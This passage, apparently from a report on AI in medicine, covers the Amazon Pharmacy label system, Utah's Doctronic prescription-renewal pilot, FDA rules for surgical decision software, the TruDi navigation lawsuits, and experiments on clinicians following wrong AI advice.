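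Language models can also help write the directions on a medicine's label. In Nature Medicine in 2024, Cristobal Pais and colleagues described a system at Amazon Pharmacy that picks out details such as the dose and frequency from a doctor's prescription and puts them into plain directions. Fixed safety rules stop it when the details don't fit together. In use, it reduced near misses by 33%, counting errors that staff catch before the medicine reaches the patient. On past prescriptions, two other language-model approaches would have produced about 1.5 and 4.4 times as many near misses as Amazon's.

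Models have improved a great deal since these tests, so current ones would probably make fewer errors. The design of the Amazon system may stay relevant longer than the error rates. It uses a language model to read messy text and fixed rules to check safety, which is similar to the division of work described in the FDA's summary of UpDoc. Neither study followed patients to see whether fewer were harmed.

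### Renewals without a doctor in Utah

Utah is testing whether AI can renew prescriptions without a doctor approving each one, in a pilot with the company Doctronic that began in January 2026. A renewal costs the patient $4, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026).

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets the rules. The parties signed it in October 2025, although it is titled a draft. The AI can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days but can't start a drug or change a dose. The list of 192 drugs excludes controlled substances and doesn't contain insulin or digoxin. It includes blood thinners such as apixaban, and glipizide, a diabetes pill that can cause low blood sugar.

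The patient proves her identity and photographs the pill bottle. The software checks a national database for a newer prescription and passes the case to a doctor if the dose or schedule has changed. The patient then answers questions about side effects, other medicines, recent illness and blood tests. She can ask for a doctor at any point. The pharmacist can see that the renewal came from an AI and can also refer it to a doctor.

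The pilot reduces review by doctors in three stages. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a doctor reviews each renewal afterward. From then on, doctors review a sample of 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

The agreement lists things to measure at each stage, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no score the AI must reach. The pilot moves forward based on the number of patients. If 250 patients are spread over 192 drugs, that is little more than one per drug. An error that affects one patient in 500 has about a 61% chance of never appearing among those 250 patients. Nonalgorithmic reports that the 250 and 1,000 apply to each group of medicines, which would be much safer, but the agreement counts patients "processed through the system" and doesn't mention groups.

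Perrone (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, that in July doctors were still reviewing every order and Doctronic expected to move to full automation soon. The latest figures come from the company's reports to the state, which local journalists obtained and Nonalgorithmic summarizes. Patients made 2,317 requests from January through September, and the AI completed fewer than 600. In 13 of the renewals that doctors reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the AI and there was a safety concern. The company reports 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events. Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing the results for the state.

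These figures don't show which stage the pilot has reached. If the thresholds apply to all patients together, the pilot could have passed its first 250 patients, given nearly 600 renewals. If they apply to each group of medicines, doctors may still have to approve most renewals in advance.

The 13 cases give a rough idea of how much the last stage would miss. If 600 renewals included 13 such cases, doctors who reviewed a random 5% to 10% of the renewals would expect to see about one of them, after the patient could already have collected the medicine.

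Even a doctor who reviews every renewal can only work with the information available. According to a JAMA Internal Medicine commentary cited in Nonalgorithmic, nothing in the public materials shows that the system can see laboratory results or doctors' notes. The system asks the patient about blood tests instead. This is a weakness for a drug such as levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, because doctors use blood tests to tell whether last year's dose is still right. A patient may report that she feels fine and had her test, without knowing that the result was abnormal.

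The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examines whether the pilot should require access to the patient's health record. It compares the AI with ordinary practice, where clinicians also renew prescriptions with incomplete information. The comparison is fair if the clinician would have renewed without opening the record, but less fair if the clinician could have opened it when something seemed odd.

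Utah's medical licensing board learned of the pilot only after the state had agreed to it. According to Perrone, eleven members asked the state to halt the pilot, citing side effects and drug interactions. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) defended the safeguards in its reply and promised to involve the board more in vetting and oversight.

In October the state announced new pilots and outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). One pilot lets an AI issue first prescriptions for acne, but a doctor must still review every case (KLIF, 2026, *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?*).

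## What does a surgeon's review add when software advises on an operation?

An operation needs a surgical indication, the judgment that its expected benefit for this patient exceeds its risk and that no alternative, including leaving the problem alone, would be better. *A Qualitative Study on Surgeon Perceptions of Risk Calculators* (Rosen, Bader and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 emergency surgeons. One described making this judgment about an 84-year-old man on a blood thinner, whose family doctor had told him to get his groin hernia fixed. The surgeon agreed that he had a hernia but advised against operating, because hernias that can still be pushed back in, as his could, very rarely strangulate (trap the bowel and cut off its blood supply) in patients like him.

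Software can contribute to an operation in three ways. It can estimate a risk, such as the chance that the patient will die within 30 days, and leave the surgeon to weigh that risk against the benefit. It can recommend for or against surgery or a referral to a surgeon, and that recommendation already reflects some weighing of risk against benefit. Or it can plan or guide the procedure, for example by building a model of a joint from a scan or showing where an instrument is inside the patient's head.

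Surgeons usually have days to question an estimate or a recommendation before anyone acts on it. When they are following a navigation screen, they can stop at any moment but may have only seconds to notice that the screen is wrong.

### Where the FDA draws its lines

The FDA's 2026 guidance on decision support includes surgical examples with very different regulatory results:

| Software | Role | FDA status |
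|---|---|---|
| List of heart failure treatments, including surgery, from clinical guidelines | Recommending | Non-device CDS, if the doctor can review its basis |
| One care pathway for chronic low back pain | Recommending | Device, with enforcement discretion |
| Care pathway for acute back pain after an injury | Recommending | Regulated device |
| Risk of death and complications 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Estimating | Device, with enforcement discretion |
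| Risk of death during surgery or the hospital stay, from near real-time measurements | Estimating | Regulated device |
| Timing of a caesarean from monitor signals | Recommending | Regulated device |
| 3D models from scans for orthopedic surgery | Planning | Regulated device |

The program for chronic back pain uses the patient's history, the duration of symptoms and documented findings to choose a single pathway, such as conservative treatment or referral to a spine surgeon. The FDA regulates software that chooses a pathway for a patient who has just fallen off a ladder, because that patient may need treatment immediately.

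The caesarean program fails all four criteria for non-device CDS. It analyzes signals from electrodes on the mother's abdomen, a fetal heart monitor and a pressure catheter in the womb, then gives an urgent and specific instruction. The orthopedic program's advice isn't urgent, and a surgeon could study its model for a week. The program is still a device because it analyzes medical images and because the FDA considers the model a specific treatment directive.

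These distinctions depend mainly on the type of data and the time available, and little on how bad a wrong decision would be. An estimate that is too high could contribute to a patient being refused a lung, yet the FDA exercises enforcement discretion for the transplant software. That is defensible because a transplant team has time to examine the estimate, but it makes the team's review the main protection.

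The back pain example is harder to defend. Enforcement discretion applies only when a single option is clinically appropriate. For many people with chronic back pain, more exercise therapy and a visit to a surgeon are both reasonable, and doctors disagree about which should come first. The example seems to assume the judgment that the doctor is supposed to review.

### Does software change the decision to operate?

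Surgeons often disagree about the same patient. In *Surgeon perception of risk and benefit in the decision to operate* (2016), surgeons judged four written cases, and differences in how they perceived risks and benefits explained 39% of the variation in their decisions to operate. Perceived danger from not operating had the largest effect. Surgeons who saw more of it were about 33 percentage points more likely to operate, compared with 19 points for those who expected more benefit from surgery. If the other 61% of the variation comes from something other than perceived risks and benefits, even a perfect risk calculator would leave much of the disagreement in place.

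*The effect of visual and numeric risk information on surgeon behavior* describes a randomized urology experiment that tested a visual risk display using written cases, including prostate cancer. *Gist overrides numeric risk perception in surgical decision-making* reports that the risk data made surgeons' numerical estimates more alike but did not do the same for their recommendations about surgery. The researchers suspected that surgeons rely on the gist, a general sense of whether an operation is dangerous or worthwhile, which may not change when the number does.

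Sometimes a calculated risk doesn't affect the decision to operate. One surgeon told Rosen and colleagues that a risk of 30% wouldn't have changed anything, because the patient needed the operation anyway. Others said they were too busy to calculate the risk, or preferred not to know how bad the odds were if they had to operate regardless. In *Attitudes about use of preoperative risk assessment tools*, a 2022 survey, only 25 of 120 surgeons and surgical residents used online calculators most or all of the time. Lack of time was the most common barrier.

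Software that recommends a treatment seems to change a minority of decisions. The review *Artificial intelligence in colorectal cancer multidisciplinary decision-making* reports a study of live meetings in which specialists discussed patients with many kinds of cancer. AI input refined 10.3% of the final recommendations and replaced 3.4%, leaving about 86% unchanged. The recommendations weren't only about surgery, and the percentages don't show whether the changes were improvements.

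In a survey on stomach cancer, *A Step Toward a Global Consensus on Gastric Cancer Resectability*, surgeons answered the same questions before and after seeing answers from ChatGPT-4o, a model that is now long out of date. Their answers moved somewhat toward guidelines and more conservative treatment, but not all of the shifts were statistically significant. About 79% of surgeons, both before and after seeing the AI's answers, distinguished between a tumor that can be physically removed and one whose removal makes sense as cancer treatment. That distinction is close to the definition of a surgical indication.

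How often surgeons agree with software doesn't show how often it influences them. *When Should I Be Associating a Lateral Extra‐Articular Procedure* compared surgeons' decisions with AI recommendations on whether to add a second procedure to a knee ligament reconstruction. On average, 91% of surgeons agreed with the AI about each of the 25 male patients, but only 76% about each of the 15 female patients. The gap could come from a weakness in the software or from surgeons treating women differently, and agreement rates alone can't show which. A hospital that found such a gap would need to review each of the women's cases.

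### Better predictions and better outcomes

There is better evidence that software helps surgeons predict. Chen, Tong and Deng reported a randomized reader study in npj Digital Medicine in 2026. Twelve surgical oncologists assessed 166 past cases of bowel cancer that had spread to the liver, with and without a machine-learning tool, with the two rounds five weeks apart.

The main measure was how well the surgeons predicted which patients would die within three years. A good forecaster should usually give a patient who died a higher risk than one who survived. With the tool, the surgeons ranked about nine more of every 100 such pairs correctly, with an uncertainty range from almost no improvement to 18 more pairs. They also took half a minute less per case and felt more confident. The benefits were greatest for junior and mid-level surgeons. The study did not follow patients to see whether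 better forecasts led to better treatment.

An earlier study by Brennan and colleagues had similar results. According to *German surgeons’ perspective on the application of artificial intelligence in clinical decision-making*, an algorithm predicted complications and deaths after surgery better than surgeons did, and physicians' assessments improved after they interacted with it.

*Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* stresses that a prediction about surgery doesn't show whether surgery is the right choice. Suppose a program correctly predicts that a patient has a 20% chance of dying within a year of an operation. Surgery looks like a good idea if the chance without it is 40%, but a bad one if that chance is 10%. The program's output is the same in both cases, so the surgeon has to compare the risks with and without surgery.

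The estimate also has to be well calibrated, meaning that if the software gives 100 patients a 10% risk, about 10 of them should have the complication. A program that ranks patients correctly can still overestimate or underestimate everyone's risk. The review *Artificial intelligence in surgical decision-making across the perioperative continuum* warns that poor calibration may lead surgeons to avoid operations that patients need, or to overtreat.

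The most encouraging results for patients come from Denmark. Researchers built a model from the records of 18,403 people who had bowel cancer surgery, tested it on 806 others, and then used it in the care of 194. The model sorted patients into four groups by their risk of dying within a year, and the hospital gave higher-risk groups more intensive care around the operation. Severe complications fell from 28.0% to 19.1%, and medical complications from 37.3% to 23.7%.

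The researchers compared patients before and after the change without randomizing them, so other improvements at the hospital may have helped. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* adds that nobody can separate the effect of the AI from that of the extra care. Perhaps a surgeon could have identified the high-risk patients just as well without the AI. Veeva's *The AIDPRO CRC Trial* describes a trial that addresses this possibility by comparing risk assessments from surgeons alone with those from surgeons using an AI model. The assessments are again used to tailor care around bowel cancer surgery.

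The Danish model was used after the decision to operate. Software may help more by changing how a hospital prepares and looks after a patient than by changing whether the patient has surgery.

### Forty clinicians and 200 knees

A surgeon's judgment also depends on the diagnosis. In an experiment published in 2023, researchers at Peking University Third Hospital measured how AI affected the diagnosis of a torn anterior cruciate ligament, a common reason for knee surgery. Forty clinicians from 20 hospitals read 200 magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans twice, once with AI and once without, at least two weeks apart. They also had each patient's history. The AI gave a diagnosis and a confidence level, and the researchers warned the clinicians not to rely completely on the AI.

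The AI was right about 91% of the time. Clinicians averaged 87% accuracy without it and 96% with it, so the combination did better than either alone. General orthopedic surgeons gained the most, going from 79% to 96%. Sports medicine experts went from 96.5% to 98%.

The experiment produced 8,000 readings with AI. In 833 of them, a correct AI diagnosis led the clinician to correct a mistake they had made without it. In 132, a clinician who had been right without AI switched to its wrong answer. These 132 were almost half of all the mistakes clinicians made with AI.

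The published percentages also show how well the clinicians caught the AI's mistakes. The AI was wrong in about 9% of the readings, and the clinicians still gave the right answer in about two-thirds of those. When they had been right on their own, they accepted the AI's wrong answer about one time in four.

In interviews afterward, clinicians denied that the AI had misled them, and one said its mistakes were obvious. A hospital therefore can't rely on surgeons' own accounts to find out how often they follow wrong advice. In a simulation, the researchers estimated that hiding the AI's answer on the scans where it was most likely to mislead would have prevented about 42% of the misleading cases.

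The clinicians spent an average of 14 seconds on each scan without AI and 9 seconds with it, and their answers didn't affect anyone's treatment. A surgeon in a clinic would also examine the knee before recommending an operation. Even when a torn ligament is correctly diagnosed, the decision to operate also depends on how unstable the knee is and what the patient wants to be able to do.

### What can a surgeon add?

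A surgeon can have information that never reached the software. Suppose a program assigns a woman with two years of back pain to conservative treatment, based on findings her doctor accurately recorded last month. At today's appointment, she mentions trouble urinating, and the surgeon finds new weakness in both legs and numbness between them. These can be signs of pressure on the nerves at the base of the spine, which may need surgery within hours.

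One surgeon whom Rosen and colleagues interviewed said that a patient's earlier cancer treatment had been the most informative fact in a case, but that a calculator had no way to include it. Another called calculators "tremendously flawed" in emergencies if they leave out physiology, meaning how well the patient's body is coping at that moment. A third said that doctors haven't always measured a patient's heart disease precisely enough to fill in a calculator's form.

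Some calculators include frailty, a patient's reduced ability to recover from stress, but a score can miss what a surgeon notices when a patient needs help getting out of a chair. The American College of Surgeons' risk calculator, one of the best known, lets the surgeon raise an estimate that seems too low for a particular patient.

Patients' goals matter as much as their medical condition. *When Intuition Meets the Algorithm* notes that patients choose based on factors like quality of life, expectations and work. One surgeon told Rosen and colleagues that some patients would take a 10% chance of surviving, while others would say they'd had a good life and refuse. A program can't recommend the right treatment for both kinds of patient unless someone enters the patient's preference.

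Surgeons can also add errors. One interviewee described the surgeon's creed as "sometimes wrong, but never in doubt." If a calculator's estimate already accounts for a patient's age of 84, a surgeon who raises it because the patient is 84 counts age twice. The best reason to depart from an estimate is a specific fact that the software didn't have, such as the new weakness in the woman's legs. A surgeon who can't name such a fact may still be right, but colleagues have no way to check, and the surgeon has less reason to think the software is wrong.

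### Nobody sees the operation that didn't happen

Surgeons have a hard time learning whether they were right to follow or reject the software. If they operate and the patient bleeds, they find out that evening. If they decide against surgery, they may never see the patient again, since a patient who gets worse may go to another hospital. Even a patient who does well might have done better with the operation.

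Suppose a surgeon follows software's advice not to operate on 50 patients, 10 of whom would have benefited from surgery. Neither the surgeon nor the software's maker can tell which 10. The surgeon may come to trust the software simply because its mistakes go unseen.

The same gap affects the data that developers use. The Danish model learned from people who had surgery. *User perceptions of machine learning models as decision support* tested a risk model in simulated cancer team meetings, using only patients who had been operated on at least a year earlier. Researchers choose such patients because their outcomes are known, but surgeons had already decided that these patients were fit enough for surgery.

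Training software only on patients who had surgery can make surgery look too safe. Suppose 100 patients have the same age, diagnoses and test results on record. Surgeons operate on the 20 who seem strongest in person, and one dies, a rate of 5%. If the surgeons had operated on all 100, 15 might have died. Software trained on the 20 would estimate a 5% risk for the next patient with the same record, even if that patient is one of the weaker ones.

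The 5% estimate will look accurate as long as surgeons keep turning down the weakest patients. If they start to rely on it and operate on more of those patients, deaths will rise. The software's track record also reflects the surgeons' judgment, so a hospital can't conclude from it that the software would do as well without them.

Randomized trials that compare surgery with other treatment are the best remedy because they show what happens to similar patients who don't have the operation. A simpler option is for a hospital to record each decision not to operate, with the software's advice and the surgeon's reason, and contact the patient a year later. This would identify patients who later had an emergency operation for the same problem, though it wouldn't prove what surgery would have done.

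### When software guides the instruments

In guided surgery, the surgeon may not be able to see what the software is reporting. Reuters investigated the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus surgery. Tuoi Tre News carries the full article, *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026). Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning to TruDi.

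TruDi had been on sale for about three years by then, and the FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. It has since received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events, including injuries to at least 10 people from late 2021 to November 2025. In most of these cases, the system allegedly gave surgeons the wrong location for their instruments. In one, a surgeon reportedly punctured the base of a patient's skull. In two others, patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery.

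Both stroke patients have sued, alleging that the AI contributed to their injuries. Acclarent denies the allegations and says it only distributed the system. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says the reports show only that someone was using TruDi when an adverse event happened. It says there is "no credible evidence to show any causal connection" between the injuries and the system or its AI. Reuters could not verify the lawsuits' claims.

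The reports can't show that AI caused the injuries. They rose roughly ninefold, from eight in three years to 100 in about four, but if surgeons used TruDi in nine times as many operations after 2021, the number of reports per operation didn't change. The FDA also cautions that its reports often lack detail, that several may describe the same incident, and that they can't establish blame on their own. Reuters counted at least 1,401 reports about devices on the FDA's list of AI products, of which at least 115 mentioned a problem with software, algorithms or programming.

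The type of error also leaves the AI's role unclear. Acclarent said its machine learning identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses. Most of the alleged errors concerned the location of the instruments, which the system already displayed before the company added AI. An update that introduced AI could still have disrupted that display, or the fault could have existed before the update. Investigators would need the software version and position data from each operation, and the number of operations with and without the AI features.

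The increase is still a good reason to investigate. According to one of the lawsuits, Acclarent aimed for only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. If documents confirmed that, it would be serious regardless of what caused these two strokes.

The lawsuits also raise the question of what a surgeon could have noticed. According to a court filing, one patient's lawyer told a judge that the surgeon's own records showed he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery." A surgeon can check a navigation system by touching an instrument to a plainly visible landmark, such as a bony ridge, and seeing whether the screen shows the instrument there. This works best before the instrument goes somewhere the surgeon can't see. If the display becomes inaccurate after that, the power to stop is of little use because nothing on the screen gives the surgeon a reason to do so.

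### What should the patient be told?

A patient can't give meaningful consent to an operation without understanding why the surgeon recommends it, and software may now be part of the reason. Surgeons don't list every textbook and computer program behind their advice, and a long list would distract patients from more important facts. A reasonable test for mentioning software is whether its role could affect the patient's choice. Surgeons probably need to mention a program that recommended the operation, or one that will show them where an artery is, but probably not one that straightens a scan image.

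If the software estimated a risk, the surgeon should give the patient the numbers for both surgery and the alternative, over the same period. The surgeon should also mention anything important that the software left out, and any disagreement with the result. The surgeon might say, "The program estimates that eight in 100 people like you have a serious complication. It doesn't take into account that you get breathless on the stairs, so I think your risk is higher."

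Surgeons can also use a calculator's estimate to steer a patient. The surgeons Rosen and colleagues interviewed described using calculators to persuade patients once they had made up their own minds, either to discourage an operation or to reassure someone reluctant to have one. One said calculators were useful if you wanted to "stack the deck against surgery." Even if the estimate is accurate, a patient who sees it only when it supports the surgeon's view is getting selected evidence. A clinic could avoid this by showing the estimate to everyone considering the same operation.

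If software will guide the instruments, the patient should know what it does, what the surgeon will do if it fails, and whether the surgeon could operate safely without it. The surgeon's financial ties to the maker may matter too. In both TruDi lawsuits, the surgeon was a consultant who, according to a federal database, received more than $550,000 from Acclarent through 2024, at least $135,000 of it related to TruDi. His lawyer said he couldn't comment because of patient privacy and the litigation. Such payments are legal and don't show that a surgeon chose the wrong tool, but a patient might want a second opinion from someone who hasn't received them.

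## How often do clinicians follow wrong advice from software?

In the summer of 2025, Qazi and colleagues tested whether training in AI protects doctors from its mistakes (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 2025). They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate an AI's answers critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) alongside ordinary medical references. Half of the physicians got ChatGPT's recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

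The physicians who got the planted errors averaged 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of about 8 to 20. Using the AI was optional, but NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups did. The researchers meant the errors to be ones a trained doctor could identify, according to the trial's registry entry on MedPath.

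The average understates the gap on the cases with planted errors because it includes three cases without them. If the two groups did equally well on those three, the gap on the other three was about 28 points.

### Was it the software or just wrong information?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that the trial may show the ordinary effect of false information. A doctor who hears a colleague's mistaken opinion, or accidentally reads another patient's blood test, will also make worse diagnoses. On this view, the result is automation bias only if the doctors trusted the advice more because it came from software.

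The trial can't settle the question, because both groups got advice from ChatGPT. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need a control group that gets the same wrong recommendations under a human expert's name. If those doctors did just as badly, the software's involvement wouldn't explain the errors.

Measuring how much harm the wrong advice did would require a group with no advice. If doctors working only with references scored 74%, the planted errors would have done almost no damage, and the gap would mostly reflect how much correct advice helped the other group. If they scored 85%, the wrong advice would account for the whole gap.

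*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) had already compared the two labels by giving physicians chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, some of it inaccurate. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers labeled some of it as coming from an AI. Radiologists rated the advice lower in quality when they thought it came from an AI. Yet the inaccurate advice made physicians significantly less accurate under either label, according to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026). This supports the reply, although doctors may feel differently about today's chatbots than about the unnamed system in 2021.

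An experiment in Spain shows how much including a group without advice can change a study's conclusions. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In some consultations, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses, while in the others it worked in the background without showing the doctor anything.

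When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 56% of the time. Doctors who couldn't see it still gave that diagnosis 39% of the time, because the cases were hard for doctors and software alike. Seeing the suggestion therefore accounts for at most the 17-point difference in this sample, which wasn't statistically significant.

A wrong diagnosis harms the patient just as much if the doctor would also have believed a colleague, but the remedy depends on why the doctor accepted it. Reminding doctors that a recommendation came from an AI won't help much if they accept human mistakes just as readily.

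### Following bad advice and missing what the software missed

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, asked 120 Australian medical students in their final two years to prescribe for nine invented patients. Each patient's list included one drug that was dangerous for that patient. The researchers measured errors of commission (following wrong advice) and errors of omission (missing what the software missed), and compared these with the errors students made without software advice.

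In a third of the scenarios, the students had no alerts. In another third, an alert identified the dangerous drug. In the rest, the software failed to flag the dangerous drug and flagged a safe one instead.

| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Faulty alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the dangerous drug | 49% | 8% | 78% |
| Left out the safe drug | 7% | 5% | 64% |

The researchers warned the students that the alerts were occasionally wrong and told them to always check the built-in drug reference. Many students evidently still assumed that a prescription was safe if no alert appeared.

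Based on the same figures, alerts that caught more than about 41% of dangerous drugs would still reduce the total number missed if students kept behaving this way. But practicing doctors might do better than students. The faulty alerts also failed to warn about one drug while falsely warning about another, so some students may have stopped looking because they thought they had already found the problem.

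Radiologists encountered both kinds of error earlier, when software began marking suspicious areas on mammograms. *Source-Dependent Deference* cites work in which incorrect prompts from the software made mammogram readers miss cancers they had found without its help.

In a later mammography experiment, Dratsch and colleagues told 27 radiologists that they were seeing suggestions from a new AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82% and 46% correctly.

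Those results are among the worst in these experiments. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, warns against applying them directly to practice, partly because the AI was simulated. They also come from comparing wrong advice with correct advice, as in the trial in Pakistan, so the difference includes both the harm from wrong advice and the loss of correct advice.

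A written draft can contain a false statement, leave out something important, or both. PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a study in which Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages with AI-written replies, four of which contained errors. The doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, according to Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025). Medical Economics reports that all but one of the doctors sent at least one reply with an error. The study tested approval of each output, in which a doctor reads every draft before it is sent.

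### Doctors stopped most of the dangerous doses

Doctors did much better in an experiment on drug doses. For *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), Festor, Nagendran and colleagues built a mock intensive care room with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. There, 38 physicians each treated six patients with sepsis. They chose doses of fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, and then saw what they believed was an AI's recommendation. Four of the six recommendations were safe, and two were dangerously high or low.

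The researchers asked the physicians whether they would stop each recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out. The physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or 92% counting those for which they asked for a second opinion instead. They also said they would stop 29% of the safe ones.

The conditions made it easier for the physicians to catch the unsafe doses. Those doses were extreme, and the physicians were not in a hurry and had already chosen their own doses. They knew that nobody had yet tested the AI prospectively.

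Among the half of the physicians whose eye-tracking glasses worked, an unsafe recommendation led them to look more at the AI's screen, but no more at the monitor or the chart. They seem to have caught the errors by recognizing a strange number, without investigating what had gone wrong. That works for a tenfold overdose but wouldn't help a nurse catch the 31-unit insulin dose, which looks ordinary.

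### Why clinicians defer

Part of the explanation is anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate what percentage of the cells in each of 20 tissue images were tumor cells. Two weeks later, the experts estimated again with an AI's figure on the screen. On average, their new estimates were about halfway between their earlier ones and the AI's.

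Moving halfway toward the AI's estimate can be reasonable, because averaging two independent estimates usually gives a better one. The experts' average error fell from about 14 percentage points to 12. But they moved toward the AI's figure whether or not it was closer to the truth than their own. It led them to move some of their 560 estimates across a 25% threshold, changing 29 from wrong to right and 38 from right to wrong.

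The study's headline figure, an automation bias rate of 7%, comes from those 38 switches. It is low partly because it is a share of all estimates, including the many where the AI was right. In the knee-scan experiment at Peking University Third Hospital, switches from a right answer to the AI's wrong one made up less than 2% of all readings, but clinicians who had been right on their own accepted the AI's wrong answer about one time in four. Some of the pathologists' 38 switches may also have been unrelated to the AI, since people don't give identical estimates two weeks apart and no group repeated the task without help.

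Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that physicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation before forming their own view. Most dosing and alert software shows its recommendation first, which should strengthen anchoring.

Accepting advice also saves effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labeled data with an AI's help and were less likely to correct its mistakes when doing so took extra work. The participants weren't clinicians, but a doctor who can either send a draft with one click or spend three minutes rewriting it faces the same choice many times a day.

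Long runs of correct output have a similar effect. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarizes older research, which found that people watching for a signal are more likely to miss it as it becomes rarer, and that operators check a machine less as it fails less often. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people supervising AI agents, participants were better at catching a hidden defect immediately after an obvious failure, but this advantage shrank if the agent got something right in between.

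A nurse can reasonably trust a program that has been right 500 times, but trust built on ordinary cases carries over to the unusual patient whose case the program handles badly.

The evidence on time pressure is mixed. Rosbach and colleagues gave the pathologists only 10 seconds for half of the images. The pathologists switched from a right answer to a wrong one 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it. With the countdown, they relied on the AI somewhat more overall, and when it misled them, their estimates were off by an average of 28 points instead of 19, though this last comparison is rough because there were so few cases. The study partly supports the FDA's view that urgency makes automation bias worse, and it is more direct evidence than the aviation paper the agency cites because its participants worked in medicine.

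Fear of being blamed for overriding the software, as with the suspicious thyroid nodule, is the least tested explanation. Festor and colleagues tested something close to it in a simulation. After a physician had decided whether to stop an unsafe dose, the nurse made up to three scripted attempts to change the physician's mind. Only two of the 38 physicians, both junior, gave way and let an unsafe dose go ahead. This is encouraging, but physicians in a simulation can't be sued and don't have to work with the same nurse the next day.

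Experience gives clinicians some protection against wrong advice. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review, found 13 studies that separated correct from incorrect advice. In those studies, experts and more self-confident users were less likely to follow incorrect advice. Among the pathologists, those who had felt sure of their unaided estimates relied less on the AI, but those who felt sure while using it relied on it more. A hospital therefore can't assume that a clinician who is confident in the final answer has checked it.

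### Sixty patients weren't enough to expose a false label

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether doctors notice a bad system from how their patients do. In two experiments, 223 physicians each treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labeled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

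The labels had no bearing on how well the drug worked. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% recovered with or without it. Afterward, the physicians rated how well the drug worked for each group, from 0 to 100.

| | Drug that works | Drug that does nothing |
|---|---|---|
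| Gave it to "highly sensitive" patients | 89% | 78% |
| Gave it to "low sensitivity" patients | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effect, "highly sensitive" | 70 | 68 |
| Rated effect, "low sensitivity" | 51 | 47 |
| Correct rating for both | 50 | 0 |

The physicians had enough information to do better. A typical physician gave the effective drug to about 27 "highly sensitive" patients, of whom 19 recovered, and to about 17 others, of whom 12 recovered, so the recovery rate was about 70% in both groups. With the useless drug, the typical physician left about 19 "low sensitivity" patients untreated and saw 13 of them recover anyway.

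In real care, the first mistake would keep a useful drug from patients with the wrong label, and the second would give patients a worthless drug, perhaps in place of one that works. Physicians who thought the AI was more reliable were no more influenced by its labels than the others, so asking physicians how much they trust a system may not show how much it influences them.

The experiments have the same gap as the trial in Pakistan, since no group saw the same labels from a human expert. Even without AI, people often credit useless treatments when most patients recover anyway. The task was also artificial. The physicians, who reported their own profession on a survey website, knew only the label for each patient, while a doctor in a clinic would have a history, an examination and test results. In one way, though, the experiment made learning easier than it is in a clinic, where a doctor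 would see the 60 patients over months, mixed with hundreds of others, and might never hear how some of them did.

Vinas and colleagues suggest that training may be part of the cause. Most physicians learn to follow tested protocols unless they have a strong reason to challenge them. The researchers didn't tell participants whether the AI had been validated, so participants may have assumed it had.

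### When changing one's mind is right

Clinicians' willingness to follow advice helps when the advice is good. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) showed 50 US physicians a video of an actor playing a patient with possible heart trouble. Half of the physicians saw a white man as the patient, and the rest saw a Black woman. The physicians answered four questions about the patient's care, got advice from GPT-4, and could then revise their answers.

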